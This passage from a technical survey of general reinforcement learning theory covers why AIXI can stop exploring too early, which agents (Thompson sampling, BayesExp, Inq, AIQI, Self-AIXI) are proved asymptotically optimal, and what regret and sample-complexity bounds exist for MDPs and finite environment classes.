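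With a discount of $0.99^t$, a failed attempt would lower a more patient agent's value by only 0.005, so a success probability of about 1 percent would justify trying. That agent would try B again after step 100 and find the reward. But Orseau proved, in papers from 2010 and 2013, that no computable discount and no choice of positive prior weights solves the problem in general. If the class contains all computable environments, then for every Bayes-optimal agent there is an environment where, from some step on, the agent's value stays exactly 1/2 below the best attainable.

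Leike gives a short proof using a deterministic world with two actions. The action "stay" gives reward 1/2, and "explore" starts a detour without reward. A detour that begins at step $t$ lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discounted weight remaining at that step is left. Suppose the agent explored infinitely often in this world.

1. Each time it explored, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$. By on-policy value convergence, the value it expected at those times would also have to approach zero.
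2. The agent never sees anything that contradicts this deterministic world, so the world's probability never falls below its prior weight $w$. The agent could earn 1/2 there by staying, so the best value it expects is always at least $w/2$.

These two conclusions contradict each other, so the agent must stop exploring after some step $t_0$. In a second world, identical up to $t_0$, exploring afterwards leads to reward 1 at every step. The agent never explores again, so it can't tell the two worlds apart and keeps earning 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

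The second world is computable and has a positive prior probability, so the agent fails even though realizability holds. The gap does not shrink or average out over time, so AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the strong, weak or in-mean sense. The proof uses the convergence theorem for predictions to show that the agent must stop exploring.

### Is optimality under a prior enough?

One reply is that a Bayesian agent was only ever supposed to be optimal with respect to its prior. Hutter wrote in 2009 that one may regard AIXI as optimal by construction, though he called this an "easy way out". He compared AIXI to John Gittins's solution to the bandit problem, which maximises expected discounted reward under a prior. On this view, theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment only measure how much harder it is to act without that knowledge.

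This reply is strong if the designer has good reasons for the prior, since no other policy does better on average by the designer's own standards. But the dogmatic agent is also Bayes-optimal, so we can infer little about how an agent will behave from its Bayes-optimality until someone has defended its prior.

Such a defence might come from a *natural* universal machine, one that excludes strange priors for a principled reason. Hutter considered finding one the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no probability distribution over machines stays unchanged under this process. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but the reference machine must then be chosen too. Their bounds suggest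 that this test would also allow many dogmatic machines. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs only about four extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the interpreter in the other direction is short if the rule is simple. Orseau's theorem would still hold even if the problem were solved perfectly, because it applies to every universal prior.

The best defence of AIXI against Orseau's result is that it can be sensible to stop exploring. Leike gives an example with 101 slot machines. The first pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. If the best machine is equally likely to be any of the other 100, a Bayesian agent with a discount of $0.9^t$ stays with the first machine and loses 1 unit of reward over 100 steps. An agent that searched for the best machine would lose about 50. The Bayesian agent never becomes optimal, but few people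 would want it to search. The case for stopping is stronger where exploration can lead into a trap. Orseau's theorem rules out a guarantee that the agent stops exploring only when the remaining possibilities are worth little in the true environment.

*Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends AIXI to quantum information, describes AIXI as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising in Hutter's sense. But every policy in this class is Pareto-optimal, and in 2009 Hutter described only a variant of AIXI as self-optimising. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) claims that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a nonzero prior probability. Orseau's theorem disproves this.

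Other papers state the guarantee more carefully. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions. It shows that their predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among their hypotheses. Its guarantee about action is relative to the agents' beliefs: when they interact, they come to follow policies that are nearly the best responses to those beliefs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, defines AIXI's optimality relative to its prior. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. The report adds that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. In the example with machines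 A and B, the agent stopped exploring while it still gave a 4 percent chance to a world in which it would lose half its reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also treats Bayes-optimality as the defining feature of AIXI, and proves long-run near-optimality in individual environments for a different agent.

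## Which agents are guaranteed to become optimal in the long run?

AIXI can stop exploring while a better option is still possible, so it may never become optimal. For several agents that never rule out further exploration, theorists have proved that the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value vanishes, or shrinks to a tolerance the designer chooses. Except for small finite classes of environments, these theorems give no upper bound on how long this takes. Over the class of all computable environments, an agent must also make some of its choices at random to be strongly optimal.

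### Why a deterministic agent must fail somewhere

The proof of Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 impossibility theorem needs only two actions, "up" and "down". In the first world, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. With a discount of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the remaining weight. If the agent begins a run of 29 "downs", its value at that moment is at most about 3/8, while the optimal value is 1/2. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so there is a step $T$ after which it never chooses "down" 29 times in a row.

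The second world is identical up to step $T$. After that, the 29th consecutive "down" pays 1, and so does every later "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both worlds and earns at most 1/2. An informed agent would keep choosing "down" and get a value of about 3/4, so the gap stays at 1/4 or more. A short program can simulate the second world, because it needs only $T$ and the length of the run. The argument resembles Orseau's proof about AIXI, but it applies to every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not.

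This argument does not apply to agents that randomise, because they have no fixed $T$ to build into the second world. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often, about 14 times on average in the first million steps, but never stops for good. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, identify this as the main advantage of random policies.

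Weak optimality requires only that the average gap vanish, so a deterministic agent can keep making runs of "down" if they become rare enough. Whether they can be rare enough depends on the discount. With $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, half of the weight remaining at step $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps. An environment can then withhold its reward until the agent makes an unbroken run from step $t$ to step $2t$. An agent that stops making such runs may miss the reward, but if it continues, each run takes up half of its steps so far, and the average gap does not vanish. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under this discount.

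Geometric discounting keeps the horizon fixed, so short runs of exploration are enough. Lattimore and Hutter found an agent that succeeds in this case. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it also begins a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. These bursts take up about a hundred of the first million steps.

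The agent eventually settles on one environment, because refuted environments drop off the list and the true one never does. Suppose the policy for that environment kept losing a noticeable amount of value. Infinitely many bursts would then begin at moments of loss, and all but finitely many would outlast the horizon. At some point one of them would, by chance, match the actions that are optimal in the true environment. That would refute the environment the agent had settled on, which is a contradiction. The agent is therefore weakly optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment. It is not computable, and no computable deterministic agent has the same guarantee, because for any such agent some computable environment gives reward 1 for every action except the one the agent would take.

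### Optimism about a finite class

If the class of environments is finite, an agent can become optimal in the long run without random actions or scheduled exploration. The agent in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) picks the environment with the highest achievable value among those consistent with its history. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation rules the environment out, and then picks again.

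When all the environments are deterministic, each contradiction eliminates at least one of them, so the contradictions must end. From then on, the agent receives exactly the value its current hypothesis predicts. Because the true environment was always among the candidates, that value is at least as high as the best attainable in reality. The agent is therefore exactly optimal from some step on.

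Sunehag and Hutter also prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent falls well short of optimal. With 100 environments and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value is more than 0.1 below the best attainable in at most about 2,300 steps. The bound does not limit how late these steps can occur, because a hypothesis may make correct predictions for a long time before it fails.

In random environments, observations may never completely rule out a false environment, so the agent discards an environment once the probability it gives the observed history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability given by any environment. With $n$ environments, the agent comes within any chosen tolerance of the optimum and stays there with probability at least $1 - z(n-1)$. For 100 environments and $z = 0.0001$, that is about 99 percent. The agent can fail because unlucky early observations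 may lead it to discard the true environment.

The argument fails for infinite classes. Suppose an optimistic agent in the first two-button world considers every possible value of $T$. After 29 unrewarded presses of "down", it can still suppose that $T$ is one step later, in which case the next press would pay 1. So it presses "down" forever and earns nothing, although "up" would have paid 1/2 each time. Sunehag and Hutter extend their result to some infinite classes, but only to *compact* ones, which finitely many environments can approximate closely.

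### BayesExp

A Bayesian agent with an infinite class of environments can measure how much it still has to learn. The *information gain* of an observation is the KL divergence from the agent's old beliefs about which environment is true to its new ones. The agent can compute the expected gain of any plan before acting.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore analysed in his 2013 doctoral thesis, uses this quantity to decide when to explore. As *AIXIjs* explains, the agent tracks the highest reward and the highest information gain it can expect. If the expected information gain exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties.

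In the room with the closed door, the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a reward of 1 forever lies behind the door, so opening it has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. Nothing that happens in the room changes this figure, so BayesExp opens the door once its threshold is low enough. Any agent has to open the door to become optimal under both hypotheses, even though it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it will lose all future reward by doing so.

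BayesExp is weakly optimal in both random and deterministic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, as it does under the discount function $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, each phase of exploration could take up a fixed share of the agent's life.

### Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampling agent explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its current beliefs, without measuring information. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent samples an environment $\rho$, follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, and then samples again.

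The agent that gave up on machine B after one failure still assigned a 4 percent chance to the hypothesis that B would start to pay after step 100. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws that hypothesis once in 25 draws on average. With a discount of 0.9, it draws a new hypothesis every 44 steps if it keeps each one for a horizon that covers 99 percent of the discounted weight. If B starts to pay, the sampler will find out after roughly 1,100 further steps on average.

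The proof that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean rests on the following chain, where $\mu$ is the true environment and $\pi^*_\nu$ the optimal policy for environment $\nu$:

$$V^{*}_{\mu} = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\rho} \le V^{*}_{\rho} = V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\rho} \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\mu}.$$

The first term is the best attainable value, and the last is the value the agent gets while it follows $\rho$'s policy. The inequality holds because no policy does better in $\rho$ than $\rho$'s optimal policy. Both approximations come from on-policy convergence. As long as an environment keeps some posterior weight, the agent keeps following that environment's optimal policy from time to time. If $\mu$ and $\rho$ made different predictions about the results of $\pi^*_\mu$ or $\pi^*_\rho$, the agent would eventually observe the difference, and one of the two environments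 would lose its weight. The true environment keeps its weight with probability 1, so the agent becomes more and more likely to draw an environment whose optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true environment.

The theorem holds however fast the horizon grows, so it covers even the discount $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, under which no deterministic agent is weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues also use it to derive sublinear regret in environments where mistakes are recoverable.

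Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent follows each sampled hypothesis for a full horizon without reconsidering. In the paper's counterexample, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 per step if it stays at home, or it can walk a two-step path to a room that actually gives no reward. For every $k$, it has a hypothesis in which the room gives a reward of 1 after step $k$, and it cannot refute that hypothesis before step $k$. It therefore sets out for the room infinitely often. After the first step on the path, it would do best to turn back, but it keeps following the sampled hypothesis and walks on. With a discount of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimal value. The trips become rarer, so the expected gap still tends to zero.

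Later papers often describe this result differently. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly optimal, both in their earlier paper and in its follow-up, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). The original theorem is about optimality in mean, which does not imply weak optimality, and Leike and colleagues explicitly left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

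### Inq and strong optimality

In 2016 nobody knew whether any random policy could be strongly optimal over all computable environments. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues showed that one could, with the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq). Like BayesExp, Inq explores to gain information, but it decides at every step whether to keep exploring.

Inq considers *expeditions* of every length $m$. An expedition is the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain from its starting point. At each step, Inq considers expeditions that start now as well as those that would have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the action prescribed by a given expedition with probability

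$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The rest of the time it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The second makes Inq explore less as it has less to learn.

The proof starts from the prior, which must have finite *entropy*, meaning that the agent's initial uncertainty about which environment is true amounts to a finite number of bits. The agent can therefore gain only a finite amount of information in expectation, and the expected gain from every expedition tends to zero. Two things follow:

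- The probability of exploring at all tends to zero, so exploration eventually costs almost nothing at any step.
- Inq's predictions become accurate for every plan of any fixed length. If they were still wrong about some plan, an expedition would have something to learn from it, and Inq would keep trying that expedition with a probability that did not vanish.

An agent that knows the results of all plans up to its horizon can choose the best one. Inq's value therefore converges with probability 1 to the best attainable value in every computable environment, including random ones. The theorem requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting, because Inq's predictions may not become accurate for plans of all lengths at once.

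Cohen and colleagues explain that Inq must be free to abandon an expedition because, if it had to finish every long one, its value would drop sharply infinitely often, as Thompson sampling's does. As a result, Inq rarely completes a long expedition. At any given step of a ten-step expedition, the probability that it takes the prescribed action because of that expedition is at most 1/1,100. The probability of doing so ten times in a row is at most about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Inq may take some of the prescribed actions for other reasons, but the theorem does not depend on that and sets no time limit.

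### AIQI, an agent without a world model

AIXI, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all maintain hypotheses about the environment. Much of practical reinforcement learning is instead *model-free*, meaning that the agent estimates how much reward each action will bring without predicting what the environment will do. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026), Yegon Kim and Juho Lee introduced Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), the first model-free agent proved to be near-optimal in the long run in general environments.

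AIQI predicts its own *return*, the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It rounds each return down to one of $M$ levels, so with 1,000 levels it records 0.7326 as 0.732. Each of its hypotheses assigns a probability to every level, given any history and next action, and AIQI combines these hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture.

The agent learns the return from step $t$ only after $H$ steps, but an ordinary sequence predictor needs each symbol before it predicts the next. AIQI therefore runs $N$ predictors in rotation, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. If $H$ is 66 and $N$ is 104, one predictor handles steps 5, 109, 213 and so on. The return from step 5 depends on the rewards from steps 5 to 70, so it is available long before that predictor's next turn at step 109. Every predictor receives all actions, observations and rewards, but only the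 returns from its own steps.

AIQI estimates the expected return of each possible action without searching through possible futures. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. This rule, called *epsilon-greedy*, is among the simplest ways to explore.

#### From one good step to a good policy

Write $Q^\pi(h,a)$ for the true value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and then behaving as AIQI does. The proof has four steps.

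1. **The predictions converge.** If the true rule for AIQI's returns is among its hypotheses, the mixture dominates it. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then makes the predictions accurate along the histories AIQI produces.

2. **They also become accurate on short detours.** AIQI gives every action a probability of at least $\tau/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. A detour of $n$ actions is therefore at most $(|A|/\tau)^n$ times rarer than if AIQI took it deliberately. Once the prediction error is small enough, it stays small even after multiplication by this factor. The spare $N-H$ steps in each rotation let the predictors evaluate such detours without returns that are not yet known.

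3. **AIQI becomes nearly optimal one step at a time.** Let $\delta_1(h) = \max_a Q^\pi(h,a) - V^\pi(h)$ be the most it could gain by changing only its next action. With accurate estimates, AIQI almost always takes the best next action, so $\delta_1$ is small.

4. **Small one-step gaps imply a small total gap.** Let $\delta_\infty(h) = V^*(h) - V^\pi(h)$ be the full gap to the optimal policy. Kim and Lee show that
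$$\delta_\infty(h) \le \delta_1(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_\infty(h')\right],$$
where $h'$ is the history one step later, after the action for which the optimal policy has the largest advantage over AIQI. Applying the inequality $L$ times gives
$$\delta_\infty(h) \le \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_1(h_l)\right],$$
where $h_l$ is the history after $l$ such steps.

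The second step is needed because an agent can be one-step optimal in the situations it usually encounters and still not be optimal overall. Suppose a corridor leads to a large reward, but AIQI would take a wrong turn inside it. AIQI correctly assigns a low value to entering, because it would then miss the reward, and changing only its first action would not help. Random exploration occasionally takes AIQI into the corridor, where it learns the right turn, and its estimate of the value of entering then rises.

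#### The parameters for a tolerance of 0.1

The theorem lets the designer choose any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero. With suitable parameters, AIQI's gap eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$, with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the requirements are:

| Parameter | Requirement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 |
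| return levels $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 |
| return horizon $H$ | smallest $H$ with $\gamma^H \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 |
| period $N$ | at least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 |

These values split the tolerance into five parts of at most 0.02 each. One part covers everything beyond the 39 steps to which the proof applies the inequality. The other four cover rounding, rewards after step 66, random actions and the remaining prediction error.

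The proof gives no bound on the time needed to reach the tolerance, because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence. With two actions, a detour of 39 steps multiplies the prediction error so much that the total variation distance must first fall below about $5 \times 10^{-130}$ for the proof to work. AIQI may do well much earlier, but the proof does not guarantee it.

Such simple exploration is enough for AIQI, although *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes simple strategies as sufficient only in much more restricted environments. AIQI has an easier target than Inq because its gap need not vanish, so it can explore at a constant rate forever and accept the small permanent loss. If its exploration rate fell as $1/t$ instead, it would have a chance of only about $t^{-29}$ of making a particular run of 29 exploratory actions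 from step $t$. Those chances add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 it would make only finitely many such runs by exploration alone.

Kim and Lee also tested a computable approximation of AIQI on rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a small grid. With the same computing time, it earned more reward than an approximation of AIXI that plans ahead, although the AIXI approximation can reach optimal play with far more computation. The theorem does not cover the tested version of AIQI, which had at most 13 return levels and no spare steps in its rotation.

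AIQI's form of the realizability condition includes its own behaviour. Its returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions, so its hypotheses must include a correct description of AIQI itself. Theorists can satisfy this *grain-of-truth* condition with hypothetical devices called reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies the same condition for agents that must predict one another.

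### Repairing the proof for Self-AIXI

AIQI developed from Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Self-AIXI has one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. It takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will then act as predicted. These learned predictions replace AIXI's exhaustive planning.

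Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward, judged by its own beliefs about the environment, converges in mean to that of the Bayes-optimal policy. The proof assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This means that, on average, its shortfall against the Bayes-optimal policy after the action that makes this shortfall largest is less than $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall after its own actions. For a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, the limit is about 1.11 times. They conjectured that the assumption holds except in exotic cases.

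The assumption is strong because Self-AIXI gets no data about how it would behave in places it never visits. If it wrongly predicts that it would act foolishly in the corridor, it stays out and never corrects the prediction. A second theorem, that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing, needs a further condition on the agent's self-predictions. Catt and colleagues had not found an interesting class of environments and policies that satisfies all its conditions.

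Kim and Lee fix the first result by adding epsilon-greedy exploration, so that Self-AIXI occasionally visits the corridor and learns how it behaves there. Steps 2 to 4 of the AIQI proof then apply almost unchanged, with the two mixtures replacing the return predictors. If the true environment and the agent's own policy are both among its hypotheses, the agent comes within a tolerance of the best attainable value in the true environment, and that tolerance depends on the exploration rate. This is stronger than convergence to the Bayes-optimal policy, which can stay far from optimal. However, adding exploration changes the agent, so the original Self-AIXI still has only the conditional theorem.

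### Learning from someone else's history

AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that AIQI produces, while Hutter's self-optimizing theorem for AIXI also covers histories produced by other policies. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is not self-optimizing, even with a small tolerance.

The counterexample uses episodes of two steps. The reward at the end is 1 if both actions are 1, 0 if only the first is 1, and 0.3 if the first is anything else. The best policy therefore always plays 1. But the history comes from a predecessor that, after starting with 1, plays 1 again only 15 percent of the time. In that history, starting with 1 earns 0.15 on average and starting with any other action earns 0.3. AIQI learns these averages correctly, so it starts with an action other than 1.

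An AIXI agent whose class contains only this environment would play 1 immediately, because it evaluates its own plan instead of the predecessor's habits. AIQI has no model of the environment, so it can't separate the value of an action from the skill of whoever took it. When AIQI acts for itself, its exploration eventually corrects the mistake.

### The agents compared

Every guarantee in the table assumes that the true environment is in the class.

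| Agent | Environment class | Kind of convergence | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent with random bursts | all deterministic computable environments | weak | geometric discount |
| Optimistic agent | any finite deterministic class | exactly optimal from some step on | geometric discount |
| Optimistic agent with threshold $z$ | any finite class of $n$ random environments | within any tolerance from some step on, with probability at least $1-z(n-1)$ | geometric discount |
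| BayesExp | computable environments, including random ones | weak | horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | any countable class | in mean | none on the growth of the horizon |
| Inq | any countable class, including all computable environments | strong | bounded horizon; prior with finite entropy |
| AIQI | any class for which its predictors have a grain of truth | strong, up to a chosen tolerance | bounded horizon; constant random exploration |
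| Self-AIXI, original | any countable class | in mean, to the Bayes-optimal value under its own beliefs | geometric discount; own policy among its hypotheses; "sensible off-policy" |
| Self-AIXI with random exploration | any countable class | strong, up to a tolerance set by the exploration rate | geometric discount; own policy among its hypotheses |

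## Can a general agent be guaranteed to learn fast?

No agent can be guaranteed to learn fast in every computable environment, because some environments contain traps and in others the rewards can stay hidden for arbitrarily long. Theorists have proved explicit bounds for smaller classes of environments. The quality of these bounds depends mostly on how much an agent can learn about the rest of the environment from one experience.

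A guarantee in the limit does not constrain how well an agent performs over a finite lifetime. A Thompson sampling agent that first acts at random for ten trillion steps still becomes optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues note that the probability of being far from optimal falls to zero at an unknown rate. They think concrete rates are probably impossible to obtain for environment classes as large as theirs.

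Finite-time guarantees come in two forms. A *regret bound* limits the total reward the agent loses over its first $m$ steps. A *sample-complexity bound* limits the number of steps at which the agent does badly. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it provides a single number $\Lambda$ such that, in every environment in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable at no more than $\Lambda$ steps. The limit of about 2,300 bad steps for an optimistic agent with 100 deterministic environments is a sample-complexity bound.

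### Two mirrored worlds

Traps make sublinear regret impossible in general, as the doors to heaven and hell showed for agents that always pick the same door. Choosing at random does not help. Suppose the left door leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) in the first world and to hell (reward 0 forever) in the second, and the right door does the reverse. If the agent picks the left door with probability $p$, its regret after $m$ steps is

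$$R_m(\text{first world}) = (1-p)\,m, \qquad R_m(\text{second world}) = p\,m.$$

The two losses add up to $m$, so any policy loses at least $m/2$, half of the attainable reward, in at least one of the worlds. Tossing a fair coin loses exactly $m/2$ in each world, and any other $p$ loses more in one of them. Each world is an MDP with three states, so the difficulty does not come from complexity.

The same agent has an excellent sample-complexity bound. After the first step every policy is optimal, so the agent makes at most one mistake, even if it ends up with nothing. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent could score well on this measure by destroying itself, since it could never act suboptimally again. A bound on mistakes describes how well the agent learns, and it implies good performance only where the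 agent can recover from its mistakes.

### When mistakes are recoverable

Leike and colleagues state precisely what recovery has to mean. An environment $\nu$ is *recoverable* if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_{\nu}\bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\bigr]\right|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The first term is the value the agent can expect from step $t$ on if it has acted optimally from the start. The second is the value it can expect if it followed another policy $\pi$ and switches to the optimal one at step $t$. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the two becomes negligible as $t$ grows, whichever policy $\pi$ the agent followed before.

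Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in one place, and needs ten steps to get back after leaving. With a discount of $0.99^t$, those ten steps carry 9.6 percent of the remaining weight at any time, so the environment is not recoverable. Under the discount $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which Leike and colleagues take from Lattimore, the effective horizon grows, and at step one million the same ten steps carry only 0.5 percent. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite POMDP is recoverable provided the agent can always get from any state that matters in the long run to any other.

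They then prove that an agent has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean and the discount meets three conditions:

- every step has a positive weight;
- the weights never increase;
- the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The proof compares the agent with the best policy in two stages. Optimality in mean brings the agent's value close to the best attainable from its own history. Recoverability brings that value close to the best attainable from an ideal history. From some step $t_0$ on, the agent's expected discounted shortfall therefore stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$. The conditions on the discount turn this into a limit on the undiscounted loss:

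$$R_m \le t_0+\varepsilon m+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,L_m,$$

where $L_m$ is the effective horizon at step $m$, leaving out a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Take a million steps, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the discount $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, for which $L_m$ is about 4,600. If $t_0$ is 10,000, the agent loses at most about 24,700 units, or 2.5 percent of the maximum. If $t_0$ is 900,000, the limit is above 900,000. The theorem shows that $t_0$ exists but gives no way to calculate it, so "sublinear" here still describes only the long run.

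Thompson sampling meets the optimality condition, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment and maximises discounted reward can have linear regret, because it may accept a permanent loss later in return for a gain now.

### Rates for finite Markov decision processes

To get a rate, theorists restrict the class much further. With slot machines, the worst-case regret grows as the square root of time, because machines with similar average payouts take many pulls to tell apart. If one machine pays $\Delta$ more on average than another, the agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls to tell which is better, and it loses up to $\Delta$ on each, or about $1/\Delta$ in total. Over $T$ steps, the regret is largest when $\Delta$ is about $1/\sqrt T$, which makes it about $\sqrt T$.

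Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that, for finite MDPs, every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some environment. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions in each state and $T$ the number of steps. $D$ is the *diameter*, which means that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second within $D$ steps on average. Roughly, the agent has $SA$ combinations of state and action to test, and after a bad move it can need about $D$ steps to get back to a good state.

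Their algorithm, UCRL2, follows the best policy for the most favourable MDP consistent with its data, and its regret is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$. For 20 states ($S$), 5 actions ($A$), a diameter ($D$) of 10 and a million steps ($T$), the lower bound on regret is about 32,000 and the upper bound about 447,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. As a share of the maximum reward, these bounds fall to 0.3 and 4.5 percent after 100 million steps. An MDP with a trap has an infinite diameter, so the upper bound is useless for it.

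Later work improved the rate by replacing the diameter with a smaller quantity, the *span*. The *bias* of a state is the extra total reward an optimal agent collects by starting there, relative to its long-run average, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. In a building where every room gives the same reward, two rooms may be 1,000 steps apart, so the diameter is large, but the span is zero because every starting room is equally good. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives a practical algorithm that reaches the best possible rate in terms of the span.

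*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies agents that must do well even if the transition probabilities differ somewhat from those they learned from. The amount of data such an agent needs depends on both the span of the original MDP and a worst-case span. One can be small while the other is large, so an environment that is easy to learn may be hard to learn robustly.

None of this progress has removed the condition on traps. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) assumes throughout that the agent can travel between all states that matter in the long run, and *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the corresponding assumption that the decision process is communicating.

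Rates also worsen when the agent cannot see the state. If it has to discover which features of its history make up the state, Leike and colleagues cite a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ as achievable. At a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. For POMDPs, *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) cites bounds on the number of mistakes that grow exponentially and cannot be substantially improved.

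### Finite lists of arbitrary environments

If we count mistakes instead of regret, the environments can be completely general, with traps and unlimited memory, as long as there are finitely many of them. For $N$ deterministic environments and a discount factor $\gamma$, Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable value in at most

$$(N-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

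steps. Each wrong hypothesis can mislead the agent only for about one effective horizon before an observation refutes it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 23 steps per wrong hypothesis.

The bound is linear in $N$, but $N$ tends to grow exponentially with the number of things the agent doesn't know. Suppose a panel has 20 buttons, and each button gives a reward of either 1 every time it is pressed or 0 every time. There are about a million such panels, which gives a bound of 24 million steps, although 20 presses are enough to learn what every button does.

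Sunehag and Hutter close this gap by treating an environment as a combination of *laws*, each of which predicts only part of what happens. For example, "button 7 gives a reward" and "button 7 never gives a reward" are both laws. Twenty buttons need 40 laws, of which 20 are true, so experience can refute at most 20. The number of refutable laws then replaces the number of wrong environments in the bound.

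| Buttons | Possible panels | Bound when counting panels | Bound when counting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 23,600 steps | 230 steps |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 24 million steps | 460 steps |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 25 billion steps | 690 steps |

In random environments a single observation may refute nothing, and histories never repeat, so the agent cannot estimate transition probabilities by counting. Lattimore and colleagues test hypotheses by the rewards they predict. Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), works as follows:

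1. It looks for the policy whose value two remaining hypotheses disagree about most.
2. If the disagreement is large, it follows that policy for one effective horizon and records how far the actual reward differs from each prediction.
3. If all disagreements are small, it follows the best policy for any remaining hypothesis, since that policy must then be nearly optimal in the true environment.
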